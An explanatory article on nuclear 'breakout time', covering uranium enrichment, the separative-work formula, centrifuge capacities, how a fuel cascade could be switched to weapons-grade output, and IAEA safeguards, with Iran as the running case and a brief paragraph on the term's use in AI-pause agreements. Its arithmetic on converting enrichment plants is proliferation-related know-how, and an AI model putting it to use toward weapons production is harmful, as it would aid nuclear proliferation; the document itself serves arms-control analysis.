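# Breakout time: how fast an enrichment plant, or an AI data center, can be turned to prohibited use

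## What is breakout time?

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to do so, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb in plants that international inspectors already know about. It can range from days to many months. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The limits in the 2015 Iran deal were meant to keep it at a year or more.

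Breakout time measures only how long it would take to make the material for a bomb. A government can have a breakout time of one week and still have no bomb, no working design for one and no intention of building one. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that people often confuse breakout time with the time needed to get a bomb, which makes a bomb look closer than it is.

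### Uranium and enrichment

Mined uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Out of every 1,000 atoms, about 993 are uranium-238 and seven are the slightly lighter uranium-235. Bomb makers and most reactor operators want uranium-235. When a neutron strikes its nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and, on average, two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium-238 usually absorbs slow neutrons without splitting and cannot drive an explosive chain reaction, as Scientific American's *Could Iran Have Been Close to Making a Nuclear Weapon?* explains. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235.

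| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% | starting material for enrichment |
| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | below 20%, usually 3 to 5% for power stations | power reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20% or more | some research reactor fuel, at the lower end |
| Weapons-grade uranium | about 90% or more | nuclear weapons |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make an explosive device from it without enriching it further (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). Breakout estimates, however, assume enrichment to about 90%, the level that weapons typically use. So when Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, it held direct-use material by the IAEA's classification but had not yet "broken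 out" in the usual sense.

### Centrifuges and cascades

The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the centre. The centrifuge produces two streams, a product with slightly more uranium-235 than the gas that went in and a waste stream, called tails, with slightly less.

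Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a single centrifuge cannot deliver a useful level of enrichment and a useful quantity at the same time. Engineers therefore connect many centrifuges in a cascade. Connecting them in series raises the enrichment, because each stage works on the output of the one before, and connecting them in parallel raises the amount of gas that flows through. Analysts measure the total effort in separative work units (SWU).

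The machines themselves do not determine where the process stops. The equipment that takes uranium to 5% will also take it to 90%, and the difference lies in how the operators run it, as a former US nuclear security official puts it in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*

### What inspectors do

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state must declare its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. A declared facility is one that its owner has reported to inspectors. The treaty also protects each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so owning an enrichment plant is not in itself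 a breach.

The agency looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at a declared facility, and material or activities that the state never declared. In the 1990s, it gave more weight to undeclared activity after some states under full safeguards were found to have been running nuclear work at undeclared sites.

A country can declare an enrichment plant and still keep inspectors out. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but by November 2026 it had still not let the agency in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had also not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at an undamaged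 power station, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Every estimate of breakout time depends on what inspectors have seen, so an estimate becomes less reliable the longer they are kept out.

Even with full access, inspectors cannot physically stop anyone. Wood and his co-authors sum up the premise of safeguards as "deterrence through timely detection". A state that expects to be caught while others can still act has less reason to attempt a violation. The IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance and that nobody can really quantify the deterrent effect. Stopping a violation is up to governments, which may fail. In 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, which demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, but Iran continued.

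### How much is enough for one bomb

A breakout estimate usually covers the time needed to produce the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The figure includes an allowance for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

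The word "contained" trips people up. The Arms Control Association, for one, writes of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, whereas the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 inside it. The total weight therefore depends on the enrichment:

- at 90%, 25 ÷ 0.90 gives about 28 kg of uranium;
- at 60%, 25 ÷ 0.60 gives about 42 kg.

In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, bases his breakout estimate on about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which corresponds to enrichment slightly above 90%.

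The 25 kg figure is one of the IAEA's significant quantities, which an advisory group proposed in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and expressly not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Experienced nuclear powers have built warheads with less. But a state that has never tested a weapon would probably want more than one, since a single untested bomb is a poor deterrent, and making material for several takes longer and gives inspectors more chances to notice. The figure could therefore be too high or too low for any particular country. Its main advantage is that everybody uses it, which makes estimates comparable.

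### From material to weapon

At the end of the breakout period, the state has enriched uranium gas. It would still have to turn the gas into metal, build a working device around it and, in most scenarios, fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this work would take several months or longer.

In the spring of 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in under a week. But before the June war, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and after the war they estimated a year, according to Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*. A headline that gives the one-week figure as the "time to a bomb" understates the time by a factor of about forty.

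The IAEA uses a much shorter figure for planning. It assumes that a state could turn a pure compound of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components within one to three weeks, not including final assembly. It also assumes that all the necessary facilities exist, the state has already tested its methods, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. The American estimates include time for Iran to learn what it did not yet know how to do.

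Breakout time covers only the production of weapons material, partly because this is the slowest and most demanding part of a first weapons programme, and partly because the later work is easier to hide. Inspectors can take measurements at an enrichment plant under safeguards, but not at a workshop they don't know exists.

### Sneak-out

A state that wanted a bomb might prefer to make the weapons material at secret sites rather than at its declared plants. This is called sneak-out. The US government has judged sneak-out the more likely route for Iran, though the Congressional Research Service notes that this may no longer be its view. The Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, counts North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya among the countries that tried it, and notes that Iran built its plants at Natanz and Fordow covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence exposed them.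 Centrifuge plants suit sneak-out because they need little electricity and can look like any other industrial building.

The Crisis Group sees this as a reason to stop fixating on breakout, and the criticism has merit. The one-year estimate behind the 2015 Iran deal assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it could not fully measure how soon Iran might get a weapon.

Still, declared plants also affect the secret route. Heinonen describes a mixed case in which a state makes low-enriched uranium openly, then finishes enriching it at a smaller hidden site. A cap on the declared stock would leave less material for this. A state that relied on secret sites alone, without its declared machines and material, would normally need much longer. Breakout time is best read as the time the fastest known route would take. Unknown routes are a separate problem for intelligence agencies and for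 inspectors with wide rights of access.

### Why the amount of warning matters

A government that banned centrifuges would give up the most economical way to make reactor fuel, but Wood and his co-authors calculate that a plant built to supply just one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Most dangerous technologies do not pose the difficulty in this form. A government could ban nerve gas factories, for example, without giving up anything it needs.

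The lower price of foreign fuel does little to dissuade such a state from enriching its own. Even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, the final cost of nuclear power would rise by less than 10%, and many governments might accept that to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Few people worried about any of this while only the nuclear powers and their close allies had centrifuges. Then the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had copied designs while working for a European enrichment company, used them in Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold the technology to Iran and Libya.

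If a peaceful plant and a weapons plant can be the same building, a great deal turns on how much warning the rest of the world would get. The arithmetic is short:

response window = breakout time − detection time

The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the violator reaching its goal. Suppose inspectors always need a month to detect and confirm a violation. If the breakout time is a year, governments then have eleven months to threaten, bargain, impose sanctions or use force. If it is one week, the state has the material it needs about three weeks before inspectors confirm the violation.

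Negotiators like breakout time because it lets them weigh limits on centrifuges against limits on stockpiles using a single measure. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks with Iran. The Arms Control Association warns that if everyone treats the significant quantity as a point of no return, a short breakout time becomes an argument for bombing, even when the government has not decided to build a weapon. Iran's breakout time shrank considerably between 2019 and 2020, but the State Department still found no sign of work on a weapon.

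Writers on AI agreements borrowed the term because they face a similar problem. The chips that run a finished AI model for customers can also train a new one. Drawing on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), the online essay *AI Breakout Time* (2026) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are specialised products whose supply chains governments can restrict and track. It proposes setting the limits of an AI pause by how long a violator would need to reach dangerous capabilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause that holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

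## Why are a few thousand centrifuges enough?

Making the uranium for a bomb takes far less enrichment work than fueling a large power reactor for a year. *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015) gives figures of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium and 120,000 for the reactor fuel. A plant with about a twenty-fourth of the capacity needed to supply that reactor could therefore make the material for one bomb every year. This would take some 6,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, or about a hundred of the machines that European fuel companies use.

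Those figures assume the state starts from natural uranium. If it has a stock of reactor fuel, it has already done most of the enrichment work, and it can finish with fewer machines or in less time.

### What separative work measures

Separative work measures how much sorting an enrichment plant does. It depends on how much uranium goes through the plant and how far its enrichment changes. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares a plant to a water pump. A pump of a given power can lift a lot of water a little way uphill, or a little water a long way. Likewise, a plant can enrich tonnes of uranium slightly for a reactor, or kilograms of it highly for a bomb.

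The work a plant can do equals the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each one and by the time they run, which is how Goldston (2026) calculates it in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*. A thousand centrifuges rated at 5 SWU a year each do 5,000 SWU of work in a year and 2,500 in six months.

The SWU is not a unit of energy, though it is easily mistaken for one. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry guide, describes it partly in terms of energy input, but Wood and colleagues state that separative work is not a measure of energy, and the guide's own figures support them. The old gaseous-diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each SWU, while modern centrifuge plants use about 50 to do the same amount of sorting.

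The electricity for enrichment now costs so little that it would hardly constrain a weapons programme. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren assumes a less efficient 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even at that rate, the electricity for 5,000 SWU would cost only $50,000 to $75,000 at American industrial prices.

### The formula

The physicist Paul Dirac worked out the theory in 1941, during Britain's research on a uranium bomb. Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs wrote what became the standard paper on it a year later, as Bernstein recounts in *Another Dirac* (2010).

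The method works like a set of accounts. Uranium enters the plant as feed and leaves as product and waste. Each kilogram gets a "value" that depends only on its share of uranium-235. The separative work is the total value that comes out minus the total value that went in:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

- P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (the tails) and feed.
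- p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, written as fractions, so that 5% is 0.05.
- V is Dirac's value function, x stands for whichever share one puts into it, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Enrichment loses no uranium, so the feed must have the same total weight, and contain the same amount of uranium-235, as the product and waste combined. For given enrichment levels of feed, product and waste, these two conditions determine how much feed each kilogram of product requires and how much waste it leaves.

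Holdren's example is one kilogram of reactor fuel at 5%, made from natural uranium at 0.7%, with 0.3% left in the waste. This requires 11.75 kg of natural uranium.

| | Kilograms | Share of uranium-235 | V | Kilograms × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 5% | 2.650 | 2.65 |
| Waste | 10.75 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 62.04 |
| Feed | 11.75 | 0.7% | 4.885 | 57.40 |

The work is 2.65 + 62.04 − 57.40, or 7.29 SWU.

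The "value" of a kilogram of uranium, V, measures how well its two isotopes are sorted. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. A kilogram of reactor fuel therefore has a lower value than a kilogram of natural uranium, which is already fairly pure uranium-238. The waste is purer still, and most of what the plant achieves in this example is to remove uranium-235 from a large quantity of it.

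The formula doesn't depend on the machines, so analysts can calculate how much enrichment work a given product requires without knowing what equipment a country has. They need to know about the equipment only to calculate how long the work would take.

### Why the first few percent take most of the work

On a scale that runs from 0.7% to 90%, uranium at 5% seems to have barely started. Measured by the work involved, it is more than two-thirds of the way there. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, has published totals for 100 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which it counts as enough for five bombs:

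| Starting material | Work still needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 19,464 SWU | none |
| Enriched up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | 69% |
| Enriched up to 60% | about 560 SWU | 97% |

The step from 5% to 60% takes 28% of the work, and the final step to weapons grade takes only 3%.

These shares are slightly low for uranium at exactly 5% or 60%. The IAEA reports Iran's stocks as enriched "up to" a given level, so Iran Watch based its calculations on 4.5% and 54%. Holdren, using exactly 5% and a slightly purer final product, gets 71%. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson 2021) gives figures for two more levels, taken from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. About 63% of the work is done at 3.67%, the highest level the 2015 Iran deal allowed, and about 90% is done at 19.75%.

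A few thousand centrifuges are enough mainly because the amount of uranium shrinks as it is enriched. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A perfect sorter that kept all seven would have to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5%, leaving 140. To get from 5% to 90%, it would have to remove only about 132 more. Counting atoms is a rough guide, because it puts the first step at 87% of the work and the formula puts it at about 70%, but it shows that most of the material is removed before the uranium reaches 5%.

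Real plants follow the same pattern. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium might end up as 120 to 130 kg of power reactor fuel, or as 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. By the time the uranium reaches reactor grade, about seven-eighths of the original tonne has gone into the waste.

Each remaining kilogram also becomes easier to sort. Bernstein compares this to searching a haystack for needles, which gets easier the more needles there are. Peierls and Fuchs reasoned that a separation device acts on all the molecules in the gas but achieves something only where two different ones meet. They took the fraction of unlike pairs to be x(1 − x), where x is the share of uranium-235. That fraction is 0.7% in natural uranium, just under 5% in reactor fuel and 24% in uranium enriched to 60%. In Dirac's theory, the work needed to create a given small difference in enrichment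 varies with the inverse square of this fraction, so a kilogram of natural uranium takes more than forty times as much work as a kilogram of reactor fuel.

A state that makes reactor fuel and later decides to enrich it to weapons grade does about the same total work as one that goes straight to weapons grade. Holdren calculates that making the fuel needed for one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 143.6 SWU and enriching it the rest of the way takes another 58.0, for a total of 201.6 SWU, compared with 202 SWU in one go.

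The legal categories match this curve poorly. By the time uranium reaches the 20% limit for low-enriched uranium, a state has done nine-tenths of the work towards weapons grade. This used to matter little because ordinary power stations use fuel far below the limit, but some advanced reactor designs need fuel close to it. A country with a large stockpile of that fuel would still legally hold only low-enriched uranium.

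Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes of June 2025. Holdren calculates that enriching the whole stock to 93% would take about 1,500 SWU, which means that Iran had done 97% of the work. Goldston assumes a final level of 90% and finds that it would take only 564 SWU, which puts the share at 99%. Most of the difference probably comes from how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Goldston's total fits a calculation that leaves much more there, which saves work but yields less product, enough for nine bombs rather than Holdren's ten by the IAEA's yardstick. The two shares differ by only two percentage points, but Holdren's estimate of the remaining work, which determines the breakout time, is more than twice Goldston's.

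### How much to leave in the waste

The same choice explains why published figures for the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium disagree, even when they all start from natural uranium. Heinonen and Henderson use 5,000 SWU. FAS gives 6,400 SWU for 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, the IAEA's significant quantity.

Bernstein explains the trade-off with orange juice. Someone with plenty of oranges can squeeze each one lightly and throw away a lot of juice, while someone with few oranges has to squeeze harder. In an enrichment plant, the oranges are natural uranium and the squeezing is separative work. Operators usually leave between 0.2 and 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste, depending on whether uranium or separative work costs them more. For one kilogram of reactor fuel, the World Nuclear Association gives 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.25%, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4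 kg if it contains 0.20%.

For weapons material the effect is larger. In Bernstein's example, raising the share left in the waste from 0.25% to 0.5% reduces the work for a kilogram of 95% uranium from 232 to 172 SWU. As FAS points out, a state in a hurry has a reason to be wasteful. So a figure such as "5,000 SWU per bomb" always depends on an assumption about how much uranium the state can spare.

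### Fuel for a reactor, material for a bomb

Wood and his co-authors estimate that a plant built to fuel one reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. This follows from two ratios. In Holdren's example, a large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of 5% enriched fuel a year, which is about 700 times the 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 28 times as much enrichment work as a kilogram of fuel, so the plant could make enough for about 700/28, or 25, bombs a year.

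Estimates of the enrichment work a reactor needs each year vary with its size and fuel. Heinonen and Henderson's 120,000 SWU is for a 1,300-megawatt reactor burning 25 tonnes of 3.75% fuel. The World Nuclear Association gives about 140,000 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor using today's richer fuel, and Holdren gives 146,000. At 5,000 SWU per bomb, a plant that can fuel one such reactor could make enough material for 24 to 29 bombs a year. This estimate overstates output by assuming that every machine works on weapons material all year without breakdowns, but understates it by assuming that the state starts from natural uranium, which the owner of a working fuel plant would not need to do.

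A plant can be far too small to fuel power reactors and still be large enough to make weapons material. One example is Iran's plant at Fordow, near Qom, which the United States exposed in 2009. Early reports said it would hold 3,000 centrifuges. FAS estimated that each would produce about 0.5 SWU a year, or 1,500 SWU a year for the whole plant. At that rate, the plant would have needed 80 to 100 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor, but just over four years to make the material for a bomb.

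Iran's whole enrichment programme was also too small to fuel its one power reactor but large enough to make material for bombs. Holdren puts its capacity before the 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. The reactor, at Bushehr, needs about 150,000, and Russia supplies its fuel. That capacity could instead have produced the material for 12 to 20 bombs a year from natural uranium. Holdren does not treat this as proof that Iran wanted a bomb. Iran may also have wanted insurance against Russia cutting off the fuel, or a start towards fuelling future reactors itself, and Holdren thinks a mixture of motives is most likely.

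Commercial plants are much larger. The Georges Besse II plant in southern France has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, so it can do 5,000 SWU in about six hours. France has had nuclear weapons for decades, but Germany and the Netherlands have none of their own, and Urenco, the European enrichment company, runs large plants in both. Every country with a commercial enrichment industry has far more capacity than a bomb requires.

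### Better machines, fewer machines

The number of centrifuges needed for a given amount of work depends on the output of each machine, which varies by a factor of several hundred. The Iranian outputs below come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), and the others come from the World Nuclear Association. The last column divides 5,000 SWU by the output.

| Centrifuge | Output per machine (SWU a year) | Machines needed for 5,000 SWU in a year |
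|---|---|---|
| Iran's IR-1 | about 0.8 | about 6,300 |
| Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 | about 4 to 5 | 1,000 to 1,250 |
| Iran's IR-6 | 6 to 10 | 500 to 830 |
| European commercial machines | 40 to 100 | 50 to 125 |
| American Centrifuge | about 350 | about 15 |

A state therefore needs a few thousand centrifuges if it uses early machines and starts from natural uranium. If it has a stock of uranium already enriched to 60%, the remaining work falls by a further factor of about thirty, and so does the number of machines it needs.

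Some of these output figures are more reliable than others. Iran Watch calculated the IR-1 figure from production data in IAEA reports. It inferred the IR-2m and IR-4 figures from the Pakistani machine on which Iran based both designs. The upper IR-6 figure is an Iranian claim and the lower one is an outside estimate. Even the lower one may be too high, because Goldston calculated from IAEA data that a group of 175 IR-6 machines delivered 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 each.

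Iranian claims may also be in a different unit. Some are based on the weight of the uranium hexafluoride gas, including the fluorine, while most analysts count only the uranium. Counting the gas makes the same centrifuge look 1.47 times as productive.

By the spring of 2025, Iran had installed about 7,260 IR-1s, 7,060 IR-2ms, 4,321 IR-4s and 3,256 IR-6s. The IR-1s made up a third of the machines but less than a tenth of the capacity, based on the lower outputs in the table. The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the plants that held these machines, according to Reuters. The count leaves out any machines that Iran made but never installed at a declared plant, because inspectors have been unable to monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch warns that better machines make sneak-out easier, because a secret site needs fewer of them.

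Reports often give only the number of centrifuges, which can mislead badly. Forecasts for the 3,000 centrifuges expected at Fordow varied widely. The US government said that the plant could make enough material for one or two bombs a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) objected that, at the rate Iran's machines were then working, one bomb would take two years, and that Iran would have to quadruple their output to match the American projection. FAS calculated that making the material for one bomb would take just over four years starting from natural uranium, but a little under a year if Iran brought in uranium already enriched to 3.5% and accepted more waste.

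The same problem came up in the negotiations for the 2015 deal, which let Iran keep enriching with 5,060 IR-1s. American officials assumed that each machine produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran's figure was 0.66. A statement by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation implied about 1.3 when Heinonen and Henderson converted it to the usual unit. On these figures, the permitted machines could have produced between about 3,300 and 6,600 SWU a year, and a bomb needs 5,000. Heinonen and Henderson wanted the final agreement to cap Iran's total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year, because Iran could improve its machines without exceeding a limit on their number.

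## Why can a centrifuge plant switch to weapons-grade uranium so quickly?

Operators can quickly change what a centrifuge plant makes because the plant holds very little gas and each stage separates the isotopes far better than older equipment did. Wood and colleagues estimate that a cascade designed for reactor fuel could start turning that fuel into highly enriched uranium "in a matter of days". Such a change would probably have taken weeks or months at the gaseous-diffusion plants that dominated the industry before centrifuges.

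The estimate covers only the start of production. The time a state then needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb depends on how many centrifuges it has and how enriched its uranium already is.

### Equilibrium time

A new or altered enrichment plant takes time to reach a steady output of its intended product. Each stage is fed by neighbouring stages, so uranium-235 has to build up along the cascade until every stage settles at its own steady level. This delay is called the equilibrium time.

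Enriched uranium takes time to move through a plant, roughly as hot water takes time to reach a tap at the end of a long pipe. The hot water arrives only after the cold water has run out, so the wait grows with the length of the pipe and the amount of water in it. The wait in an enrichment plant is longer than this comparison suggests, because each stage sends only part of its gas forward and returns the rest for another pass. The more often the gas is returned, the more slowly the uranium-235 advances.

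People who built enrichment plants knew about this delay from the beginning. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 official account of the wartime bomb project, uses the term "hold-up" for the material tied up in a plant. It puts the wait at "perhaps weeks or months" for a plant with a large hold-up, and says this must be added to the construction time. The delay that slowed the bomb builders would have given useful warning to anyone watching a peaceful plant for signs of misuse.

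The equilibrium time is therefore short when each stage holds little gas and the uranium has few stages to pass through, and both are true of centrifuge plants.

### A few grams of gas

A centrifuge can hold only a few grams of uranium hexafluoride gas. The spin presses the gas against the wall, and too much of it would condense there, unbalance the rotor and crash the machine. Wood and his co-authors calculate that, because each machine holds so little, operators can flush one machine, or a whole stage of machines working side by side, in less than an hour.

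Even a large number of centrifuges holds little gas. If "a few grams" per machine means two to five, the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could use for enrichment under the 2015 deal would have held 10 to 25 kg in their rotors. Very little of the old, weakly enriched material therefore remains to dilute the new product.

A centrifuge plant is quick to change because each machine holds very little gas. This is a commercial weakness, since each machine also processes little gas and a fuel plant therefore needs many of them.

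### How much each stage separates

Engineers measure the performance of a single stage by its separation factor. They take the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product and divide it by the same ratio in the waste:

separation factor = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [w/(1 − w)]

As before, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the product and the waste. A factor of 1 would mean the stage had not enriched the uranium.

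Wood and his co-authors give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges and a maximum of 1.004 for gaseous diffusion. Suppose the waste from a stage contains seven atoms of uranium-235 for every 993 of uranium-238, as natural uranium does. The product of a centrifuge stage would then contain 8.4 to 10.5 atoms of uranium-235 for every 993 of uranium-238, and the product of a diffusion stage would contain at most 7.03.

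These gains multiply from one stage to the next, like compound interest. Because the gain per stage is only 0.4% in a diffusion plant, compared with 20% to 50% in a centrifuge plant, a diffusion plant needs roughly 45 to 100 times as many stages to reach the same enrichment.

The reason for the difference lies in the physics of the two methods. In a diffusion plant, pumps push the gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often because they move slightly faster. The advantage is tiny. A molecule of uranium hexafluoride weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, and the speeds differ only by the square root of that ratio:

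√(352/349) = 1.0043

The speeds of individual molecules also vary so much that the two groups overlap almost completely. According to the Smyth Report, more than 49% of the light molecules move no faster than the median heavy one. Better engineering cannot reduce this overlap, because the weights of the molecules determine it.

Separation in a centrifuge depends on the difference between the two molecules' weights, which is three units, and not on their ratio. The six fluorine atoms in each molecule bring the ratio closer to 1 but leave the difference unchanged. Designers can increase the separation by spinning the rotor faster. The gas also circulates up and down inside the cylinder, which repeats the separation along its length, so one machine separates the gas much more than the spin alone would.

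### Why diffusion plants were slow

A diffusion plant, by contrast, needed a great many stages and held a large amount of gas in them. The Smyth Report's estimate of weeks or months is for plants with a large hold-up, so it fits diffusion well.

If the owner of a diffusion plant had tried to reach high enrichment by running the product back through the plant, each new round would have meant another long wait.

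The delay depends on the plant's size and its target enrichment, since a higher target means more stages and more uranium-235 to build up in them. The Smyth Report's estimate is also for new plants, not converted ones. Converting a plant avoids the construction time, but its stages still have to settle at new enrichment levels.

A single centrifuge stage takes less than an hour to flush, but a whole cascade takes longer to settle. Wood and his co-authors do not say how much of their "matter of days" is settling time and how much, if any, is the practical work of the changeover.

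Diffusion plants have almost disappeared, for commercial reasons. Nuclear Engineering International reported that France's Georges Besse plant stopped production after 33 years, when a centrifuge plant that needs far less electricity replaced it. Paducah in Kentucky, the last diffusion plant in the world according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed*, stopped enriching in 2013 and went back to the Department of Energy. The World Nuclear Association lists centrifuges as today's commercial process and mentions one possible successor, laser enrichment. Its developers hope to separate more in each step than a centrifuge does, so the industry is unlikely to return to slow plants.

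### Two ways to change over

A state with a working plant and a stock of reactor fuel could make weapons-grade uranium in two ways. It could pass the low-enriched uranium through the existing cascades again, which Wood and his co-authors call batch recycling. Or it could first rearrange the machines into cascades suited to high enrichment.

Batch recycling can start within days, but it is less efficient. The operators built the cascade to take in natural uranium and leave very little uranium-235 in the waste. When they feed it reactor fuel instead, the waste contains much more uranium-235, including a good part of what they had already concentrated. They can save this material for later, but they can't use it in the first bomb. The plant's proportions are also wrong, because it was designed to handle large amounts of weakly enriched gas, not small amounts of highly enriched gas.

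Rearranging the machines avoids much of this waste. The plant has to stop while the work goes on, though, so production starts later.

Which option is faster depends on how much material the state wants. Suppose, as an invented example, that batch recycling starts after 5 days and yields one bomb's worth every 60 days, while rearranging the plant takes 40 days and then yields one bomb's worth every 40. Batch recycling delivers the first bomb's worth on day 65, and rearranging delivers it on day 80. But the rearranged plant has enough for three bombs on day 160, 25 days before batch recycling does. A government that cares only about the first bomb would accept the waste of batch recycling, but one that wants a small arsenal before it reveals anything might choose to rearrange the plant.

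The size of the stock also matters, because batch recycling uses more low-enriched uranium per bomb. A state with a small stock might run out before it had enough weapons-grade material. A limit on the stock can therefore lengthen production and, if it is low enough, rule out batch recycling, the option that starts soonest. The state would then have to rearrange its machines or first spend months making more low-enriched uranium.

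Rearranging the equipment also involves physical work that an inspector might see, as inspectors saw Iran's undeclared changes at Fordow in 2023. Batch recycling can leave the equipment looking much as it did before.

### The minimum delay that disappeared

A state can shorten the production time by adding machines in parallel with the ones it has. The extra machines do not shorten the equilibrium time, because the uranium still has to pass through the same number of stages. Breakout time therefore cannot fall below the time it takes to change the plant over and let it reach equilibrium, however much capacity the state builds.

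This minimum was weeks or more for diffusion plants and is days for centrifuge plants. The difference hardly matters if the plant is small, because one that can do 5,000 SWU a year and has to start from natural uranium needs a year to make the material for one bomb.

In a large plant, or one with a highly enriched stock, the minimum delay makes up nearly all of the breakout time. Iran in the spring of 2025 is an extreme example. Iran Watch puts the last step from 60% at 560 SWU for 100 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about 157 SWU for the 28 kg in one bomb's worth. Holdren estimates the whole programme's capacity at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, enough to do that work in less than a day. It would take longer in practice, because no plant would put every machine on the task at once. Still, most of the Defense Intelligence Agency's "probably less than one week" must be for things other than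 enrichment at full capacity. A diffusion plant with the same stock and capacity would have taken weeks to reach a steady product.

Suppose again that inspectors need a month to detect and confirm a violation. If the equilibrium time is two months, governments have at least a month left to respond, however large the plant is. If it is only a few days, they have no guaranteed time to respond, and any warning must come from limits on machines and stocks.

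### Safeguards and the loss of time

Governments designed the safeguards system when enrichment was slow and rare. Until the 1970s most enrichment was done by gaseous diffusion, which only the richest and most technically advanced countries could afford, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). American researchers had tried centrifuges during the Second World War, but they had no bearings that could reliably withstand the speed. In 1945 the Smyth Report grouped centrifuges, which later became the fast option, with other methods whose hold-up and starting times were "usually high".

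Wood and his co-authors conclude that rapid breakout makes safeguards "largely ineffective", because a state could have its weapons before others had time to respond politically. An assessment of the safeguards system from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly argues that, with centrifuge enrichment, timely detection "will always be very difficult, if not impossible". It recommends adding other measures, such as greater openness about nuclear programmes and more sharing of intelligence with the IAEA, and making sure that violators can expect consequences.

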